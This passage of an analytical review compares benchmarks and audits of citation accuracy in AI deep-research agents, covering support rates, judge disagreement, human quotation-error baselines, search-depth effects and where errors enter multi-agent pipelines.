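| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 72.1% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | 59.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 score almost the same on link validity and topical relevance, but they differ by 29 percentage points on factual accuracy, the share of claims that their cited sources support. The average of the three scores puts some models in the wrong order for a reader who wants to verify claims. GPT-5 Mini has a higher average than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its factual accuracy is almost 10 percentage points lower.

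Failed links explain little of the low support among the leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most failed links of these models, but excluding those links would raise its support only from 48.5% to about 51.5%.

Pixtral Large scores higher than GPT-5.4 on support, but it produced cited reports for only one question in six. Those questions may have been easier than the rest, so a fair comparison would use only questions that both models answered. Its sample may also be as small as 37 pairs, the smallest number that fits both its relevance score (24 pairs) and its support score (19 pairs). With 37 pairs, the 95% interval for support would run from 36% to 67%, before accounting for pairs that come from the same report. By contrast, GPT-5.4's link score comes from 2,159 checks, of which one failed.

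The number of questions is uncertain too. Onweller and colleagues report 130, but several of the success rates are impossible with that number. For example, 21 successes out of 130 would be 16.2% and 22 would be 16.9%, so neither gives Pixtral Large's 16.7%. All the rates fit 30 questions, or a multiple of 30. With 30 questions, Pixtral Large would have produced five cited reports and Claude Haiku 4.5 would have produced 25.

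Onweller and colleagues publish totals for each test but not how many citations passed each combination of tests. The totals still limit how large or small the overlap can be. For GPT-5.4, at least 41.4% of pairs (93.7% + 47.7% − 100%) and at most 47.7% passed both the topic and support tests. Between 44% and 51% of its pages on the right topic therefore supported the claim. The range is 76% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% to 79% for Pixtral Large, which is too wide to be useful. Publishing the share of pairs that passed both tests for each model would remove this uncertainty.

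Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the table, so these scores are best read as evidence of how the three measures can diverge. More recent work suggests that citation errors persist. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026) traces them through three open multi-agent research systems. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem shifted from hallucinated content in other agents' output to citation errors by the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the rest. Targeted changes raised the share of claims with supporting citations by a modest 5 percentage points.

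### The audit of medical citations

Jeong checked separately whether cited sources existed and whether they supported the claims. Three open-weight models answered unsolved questions in biomedicine. The models could use ten search tools, including PubMed and a clinical trial registry, for up to ten rounds. Of the 4,863 identifiers they cited, about 35 (0.7%) led to no record.

A judge model then used the title and abstract of each paper with a real identifier to classify its support for the claim as full, partial or none. The first judge, GLM-5.1, was also one of the audited models. The second judge was Claude Opus 4.7, from a different developer.

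| Model | Identifiers that exist | Citations judged | Full support | Partial support | No support | No support, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 99.3% | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The overall rate of 15.9% comes from pooling all the citations, most of which came from DeepSeek-V4. Averaging the three models' rates instead gives 30.0%, mainly because GLM-5.1, which had only 97 citations, did poorly.

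Partial support affects the result more than the headline rates suggest. The first judge found partial support for 46.7% of citations and full support for about 37%, while the second found partial support for 28.1% and full support for about 61%. The judges therefore differed by only 5 points on citations with no support but by 24 points on those with full support. Jeong also had 25 of the partially supported citations judged again under a stricter yes-or-no rule, and 10 failed. Jeong estimates that applying this rule throughout could raise the share of unsupportive citations to about 25%.

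The judges' agreement with a human reader was low. The reader, either Jeong or someone else, wasn't a medical specialist and assessed 50 citations from their titles and abstracts without seeing the judges' verdicts. The sample deliberately included many citations that the judges had rejected or disagreed about. The reader rejected 6, the second judge 11 and the first judge 18. Both judges also rejected 5 of the reader's 6. Cohen's kappa with the reader was 0.51 for the second judge and 0.29 for the first, compared with 0.755 between the two judges on a different sample.

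The judges may be too strict, in which case the true rate is below 15.9%. Or the reader may have accepted papers because they were on the right topic, in which case a specialist would reject more. Only specialists reading the same papers could settle this. Reading only abstracts seems to have mattered less, since 16.1% of 149 citations checked against full texts were unsupportive.

Jeong also fixed two problems. Counting rate-limit errors as missing records had inflated the fabrication rate more than tenfold. The judge had also marked citations as unsupported when the program had extracted no claim, so Jeong extracted those claims again and had both judges reassess them.

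Scoring whole answers would have missed many of the bad citations. Answers with an unsupportive citation were about as likely as other answers to pass a separate check for supporting evidence. Of the answers with an unsupportive citation that passed, 73% also contained a citation that supported its claim, so one good source can make an answer look well supported despite a bad citation.

The audit also shows a risk in using AI-written reference answers in benchmarks. Jeong checked about 360 citations in such answers and found that nearly all led to real papers, but about 74% of the papers didn't support the claim they were cited for. Jeong therefore didn't use those citations to score the models.

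### Why benchmarks disagree

Du and colleagues report much higher support in DeepResearch Bench than Onweller and colleagues do, even though Onweller's later study took some of its questions from that benchmark. Of the 16 systems that Du and colleagues tested, 13 had a citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, including the four deep research agents, which scored between 78% and 90%. The other three, all search models from Perplexity, scored 39%, 49% and 74%.

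Several differences could explain the gap. Onweller and colleagues use backward attribution, while Du and colleagues merge repeated claims and average over reports. The studies also use different judges. The earlier study tested commercial products, while the later one ran each model inside the researchers' own agent. Scoring one set of reports with both methods would show how much of the gap comes from the measurement.

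*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, uses "citation quality" to mean whether a report cites primary sources, such as official documents, which none of the three scores measures. Experts wrote criteria for each of 100 research tasks, and about 12% of the criteria concern citing primary sources. A report that accurately cites a newspaper could lose points for not citing the government report behind the story. The best citation score was 64.6% with criteria weighted by importance, and the best unweighted pass rate was 76.0%.

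A report's pass rate can differ from its weighted score. Suppose a report earns 10 points for citing a company's official filing and 5 for citing a regulator's data, and loses 10 for citing an anonymous blog. A report that cites only the regulator's data meets two of the three criteria, because it also avoids the blog, so its pass rate is 67%. Its weighted score is 33%, because it earns 5 of a possible 15 points.

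The results for three companies' deep research products depend heavily on the benchmark. The middle column comes from the 2025 study by Fan and colleagues that allowed partial support.

| Product | Du and colleagues, citation accuracy | Fan and colleagues, full support | *DRACO*, citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 56% | 64.6% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 55% | 51.5% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 71% | 45.8% |

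OpenAI's product comes last in two columns and first in the other. The versions differ, so some of the changes in rank may be real, but a buyer who saw only one column could easily draw the wrong conclusion. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark for professional research tasks, warns that such comparisons must account for experimental settings, model versions and how each metric is defined.

The choice of judge can change scores just as much. In *DRACO*, the best system's overall score, which covers much more than citations, was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top four systems stayed in the same order, but OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and lost to it with the other two.

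This makes it hard to use *DRACO* to track progress. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists an overall score of 65.3% for Claude Fable 5. That is lower than the 70.5% for Perplexity's older system, but it comes from a different judge, which Steel.dev describes as stricter. It also covers only 93 of the 100 tasks, because content filters blocked the other seven.

A citation score that counts uncited claims can fall close to zero. *DREAM* (2026) gave Smolagents, an open-source research agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, a "citation integrity" score of 4.78, mainly because the agent rarely cited sources for its claims. The same agent scored 58.15 for factuality. A very low citation score can therefore mean that a report has few citations, rather than that most of them are bad.

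### How often human authors misquote their sources

Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies in which people checked about 32,000 statements in the medical literature against the sources they cited. An estimated 16.9% of the statements misreported their source in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

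About half of these errors were major, meaning the source didn't support the claim at all. Major errors affected 8.0% of statements (6.4% to 10.0%). In one case, the sources cited for a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome never mentioned the condition. Minor errors are slips such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes citations to a paper that was only repeating someone else's finding.

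Error rates varied widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study could plausibly find a total error rate from 5% to 46% and a major error rate from 2% to 26%. They found no improvement over the decades the studies cover.

The error rate in Baethge and Jergas's newer review is lower than in their earlier one mostly because they changed the denominator. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total error rate at 25.4%, based on 28 studies. Some of those studies had divided by the number of references instead of the number of statements, although authors often cite one reference several times. For the newer review, Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing number of statements. When they applied the same method to the 28 older studies, the rate fell to 17.0%, almost the same as the new figure.

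The closest AI comparison is Jeong's audit, which also covers medicine. Its two judges found no support for 15.9% and 10.6% of real citations, compared with a major error rate of 8.0% in the human literature. The AI rates are higher but well within the range that human studies reported. The gap looks larger for citations with no fault. About 83% of the human citations were correct, while Jeong's judges found full support for only 37% and about 61%.

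That second comparison is less fair to the models. A language model judge may label a citation "partial" because the abstract leaves out one detail of the claim, but a human checker with the full paper might not count that omission as an error. The tasks also differ, since most of the human statements come from peer-reviewed articles, while the models answered open questions without an editor. A better test would give the same checkers a mix of human-written and AI-written reports on the same questions, without telling them which were which.

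## How more searching and more citations affect the scores

When Onweller and colleagues let research agents search more, a smaller share of the agents' citations supported the claims they were cited for. The experiment doesn't show why, and part of the drop could come from how the study pairs and scores citations.

### The search-depth experiment

The experiment tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 under seven limits on tool calls (requests to tools such as web search). The table shows the share of claim–citation pairs in which the cited page supported the claim.

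| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Link validity and topical relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

The paper's abstract gives the average fall in support as about 42%, but this is 42 percentage points. Support fell by 61.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 points for Claude. Relative to each model's initial score, support fell by 79% and 28%, or 53% on average.

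The paper doesn't give the number of pairs behind each percentage. The smallest samples that fit the published figures are 14 pairs for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude at a limit of 2 calls, and 120 and 19 at a limit of 150. The real samples may be several times larger. With the smallest samples, Claude's 95% intervals would be 38% to 96% at 2 calls and 36% to 77% at 150, so those two results alone couldn't establish a decline. The almost steady fall across seven limits is better evidence. GPT-5.4's intervals would be 52% to 92% and 11% to 24%, which don't overlap, but they are too narrow if many of the pairs came from the same few reports.

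An agent may also make fewer calls than its limit allows. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026), an agent that answers questions from linked data averaged only 11 to 13 rounds of tool use when the limit was high enough that it rarely cut the agent off, even with 50 calls available. If GPT-5.4 usually stopped before its 100th call, raising the limit to 150 would barely change its searching, and something else must have caused the drop from 37.2% to 16.7%.

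The results are also hard to reconcile with the same paper's main benchmark. Leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls there, yet GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% on support, higher than at any limit of 10 or more in the search-depth experiment. The paper doesn't say whether the 73 to 211 calls are per question. If they are totals for 30 questions, each report took about 2 to 7 calls, and 47.7% would fit between GPT-5.4's first two results. But that wouldn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% in the main benchmark, below all seven of its results in the search-depth experiment. Differences in the questions or settings probably affected the scores.

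### Too much material, or something else

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. They argue that as a model gathers more sources, it can still choose pages on the right subject but combines their facts less accurately, which would explain why only support fell.

Studies of answer accuracy give mixed support to the idea that more searching makes agents worse. In *PaperMind* (2026), a test of reasoning about scientific papers, accuracy rose as the limit on tool calls increased from 4 to 8, then fell slightly at 10, possibly because the longer context diluted the evidence. But in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which compares ways of training research agents, the agents that made more tool calls were more accurate. *DeepStress* (2026), a test of search agents, reports that models set to reason at length kept benefiting from limits above about 50 calls. These studies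 don't show how more searching affects citations, because an agent can reach the right answer and link it to the wrong page.

Backward attribution, which applies a link to the uncited sentences before it, could produce the same pattern without any overload. If a page always supported the sentence with the link and never the earlier ones, a support score of 78.6% would correspond to about 1.3 sentences per link, and a score of 16.7% to 6 sentences. GPT-5.4's whole decline could then come from writing longer passages before each link. This is an extreme case, since a page often supports some of the earlier sentences too. Backward attribution would also explain the stable relevance scores, because sentences in the same passage usually share a topic.

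Another possibility is that agents make harder claims when they search more. A report based on two searches may stick to well-known facts, while a longer investigation may turn up specific figures and disputed findings. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in Chinese legal research reports. They gave one model a tool for searching statutes, then added a tool for searching court cases. The number of cases it cited rose from 2 to 146, and its trust score fell from 0.795 to 0.743. This score combines whether a source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim.

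The model cited statutes about as accurately as before, with each of the three component scores changing by less than 0.01. Its case citations scored lower than its statute citations on all three, so most of the fall came from adding a harder kind of citation. When Li and colleagues also added web search, tool calls rose from about 4.2 to 6.1 per report and the trust score barely changed.

The judge may also miss more of the evidence in deeper reports. If longer searches lead to longer documents, the supporting passage is more likely to lie beyond the text that the judge reads. To explain all of GPT-5.4's fall, the share of evidence that the judge reads would have to drop by about 79%, which seems unlikely.

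Deeper reports may also contain more claims that combine several sources, but the judge assesses each source alone. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) scored two versions of their research agent this way and found a difference in citation accuracy. When they instead judged all of a claim's citations together in 20 cases, the versions scored 90.5% and 90.4%.

Finally, an agent that collects more pages may read less of each. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model that runs on a laptop write reports on 63 research questions, using either the first 400 or the first 1,500 characters of the same retrieved papers. Support rose from 45% to 58% with the longer extracts, and a second judge found a similar rise. The model did better with more text in total, whereas a simple overload theory predicts that it would do worse. Even the longer extracts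 were short, though, and a leading model with hundreds of full pages may behave differently.

### How to separate the explanations

A better experiment would use the same questions at every limit, record how many calls each agent made, and save the pages it read. For each alternative explanation, the table lists a change that should make the fall in support smaller if that explanation is right.

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment |
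|---|---|
| Longer passages before each link | Score only the sentences that have links |
| Evidence outside the judge's view | Let the judge read the full pages |
| Claims that combine sources | Judge all of a claim's sources together |
| Harder claims | Ask for the same list of facts at every limit |
| Less text read from each page | Show the model equal amounts of every page |

Onweller and colleagues could apply the scoring changes to the reports they already have, provided they kept the pages.

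Researchers could test for overload more directly by giving a model the pages it needs for a fixed set of facts, then adding 10, 50 or 100 other pages on the same subject. If support falls as pages are added, and the scoring problems have been removed, overload is the likely cause.

Researchers would need about 80 independent pairs at each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%. With 20 pairs per report and the modest similarity within reports assumed earlier (ρ = 0.1), the requirement rises to about 230 pairs, or 12 reports, at each limit.

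### Systems that cite more

*Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) reports no relationship between the number of relevant papers Asta found and the number it cited. In half of the queries, Asta cited more papers than its search had marked as relevant.

Onweller and colleagues argue that citing more also reduces accuracy. OpenAI's models produced the most citations and scored between 39% and 59% on support, compared with 52% to 77% for Anthropic's. The paper describes Google's two models, which scored 45% and 49%, as a middle ground, but their average of 46.9% is the lowest of the three companies, below OpenAI's 49.9%. If Google's models cited less than OpenAI's, as the paper implies, they had both fewer citations and lower average support, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off.

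The share of fabricated links that Rao and colleagues found also did not rise steadily with the number of URLs. Gemini's deep research agent produced the most URLs, 113 per query, and had the highest fabrication rate, 13.3%. But OpenAI's agent produced 41 per query with a rate of only 3.5%, and GPT-4o with search produced about 4 with a rate of 8.8%.

Across all ten systems, the rank correlation between the number of links and the share of them that were fabricated is −0.2, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. Without Gemini's agent, it is −0.65, so among the other nine systems, those with more links tended to fabricate a smaller share. The impression that more links go with more fabrication comes from Gemini's agent alone.

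Even a strong correlation across systems between the number of citations and errors wouldn't show that citing more causes errors. The systems differ in their models, search tools and instructions, any of which could affect both the number of citations and their quality. A system might cite a page only when the match is obvious, which would lower its number of citations and raise its support score without making it better at reading sources. Li and colleagues report a correlation of −0.92 between the number of references and trust across nine system settings, but four of those settings use the same model with different tools. They warn against concluding that fewer citations are better.

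Difficult questions can also increase both searching and errors. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5 consulted a median of 30 sources when writing a reference to a popular paper and at least 64 for a recent or little-cited one. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of hard web-search questions about Korea, most models searched more on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Yet doubling the limit from 10 to 20 searches changed accuracy by −1 percentage point for one model and +4 for another, so the correlation can be misleading about the effect of more searching.

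To measure how the number of citations alone affects the scores, researchers would have to give one model the same pages and vary only how many citations it must include.

A large number of citations can still be useful to a reader who checks the links. In the 2025 tests by Du and colleagues, reports from Gemini's deep research agent averaged 111 supported citations, the most of any system. Its citation accuracy was 81.4%, so the average report would also contain about 25 unsupported citations.

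### Where the errors enter

In a system with several agents, an error in the final report may have begun much earlier. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces such errors in three open systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, using 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. A language model compares each sampled sentence with the material that the agent had in front of it:

1. If that material doesn't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination.
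2. If the support comes only from text that had no citation, the agent has relied on uncited input.
3. If cited text supports the sentence but the agent gives no citation, the output is uncited.
4. If the agent gives citations but leaves out ones that the sentence needs, its citations are insufficient.

On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the method chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time (kappa 0.62). The table shows how often agents made any of these errors at each stage.

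| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarise one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarise several search results | 62.0% | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft the report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assemble the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made few errors when they handled a single page but many when they combined several. Differences between models could explain some of this, but probably not in MS-Agent, where the more capable model made far more errors. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano to summarise single pages and the more capable GPT-5 mini to write notes and draft the report. Most of GPT-5 mini's errors were hallucinations. These results are better evidence than the search-depth experiment that combining sources is difficult, but they don't show that the difficulty grows with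 the number of sources.

The method also traces unsupported sentences in the final report back to their origin. It starts with the orchestrator, which assembles the report. If the orchestrator's sentence matches its input, the method checks the agent that supplied that input, and so on until it finds an error or reaches a web page. The orchestrator was the origin of 84.7% of errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. These shares may overstate the orchestrator's role, because the method stops at the first error it finds and can miss an earlier one.

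The orchestrators also made different kinds of errors. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator and 99% of those by MS-Agent's involved citations rather than invented content. MS-Agent sometimes cited the ID numbers of its own internal notes, which readers can't open. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a much smaller model at every stage, 95% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations, often precise statistics attributed to pages that didn't contain them.

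One error in AI-Q began when a search tool summarised articles about a new US Space Force office. The summary included a claim, found in none of the articles, that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases. A research agent repeated the claim with links to the articles, and the orchestrator repeated both. The resulting sentence cited real, relevant articles that did not support it, even though the orchestrator had summarised its notes faithfully.

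The researchers tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the research notes with snippets from the cited pages, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Among sentences that needed a citation, the share with a supporting one rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the first change and 69.6% with the second. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance. Every version answered the same 50 questions, so comparing the results question by question might settle this.
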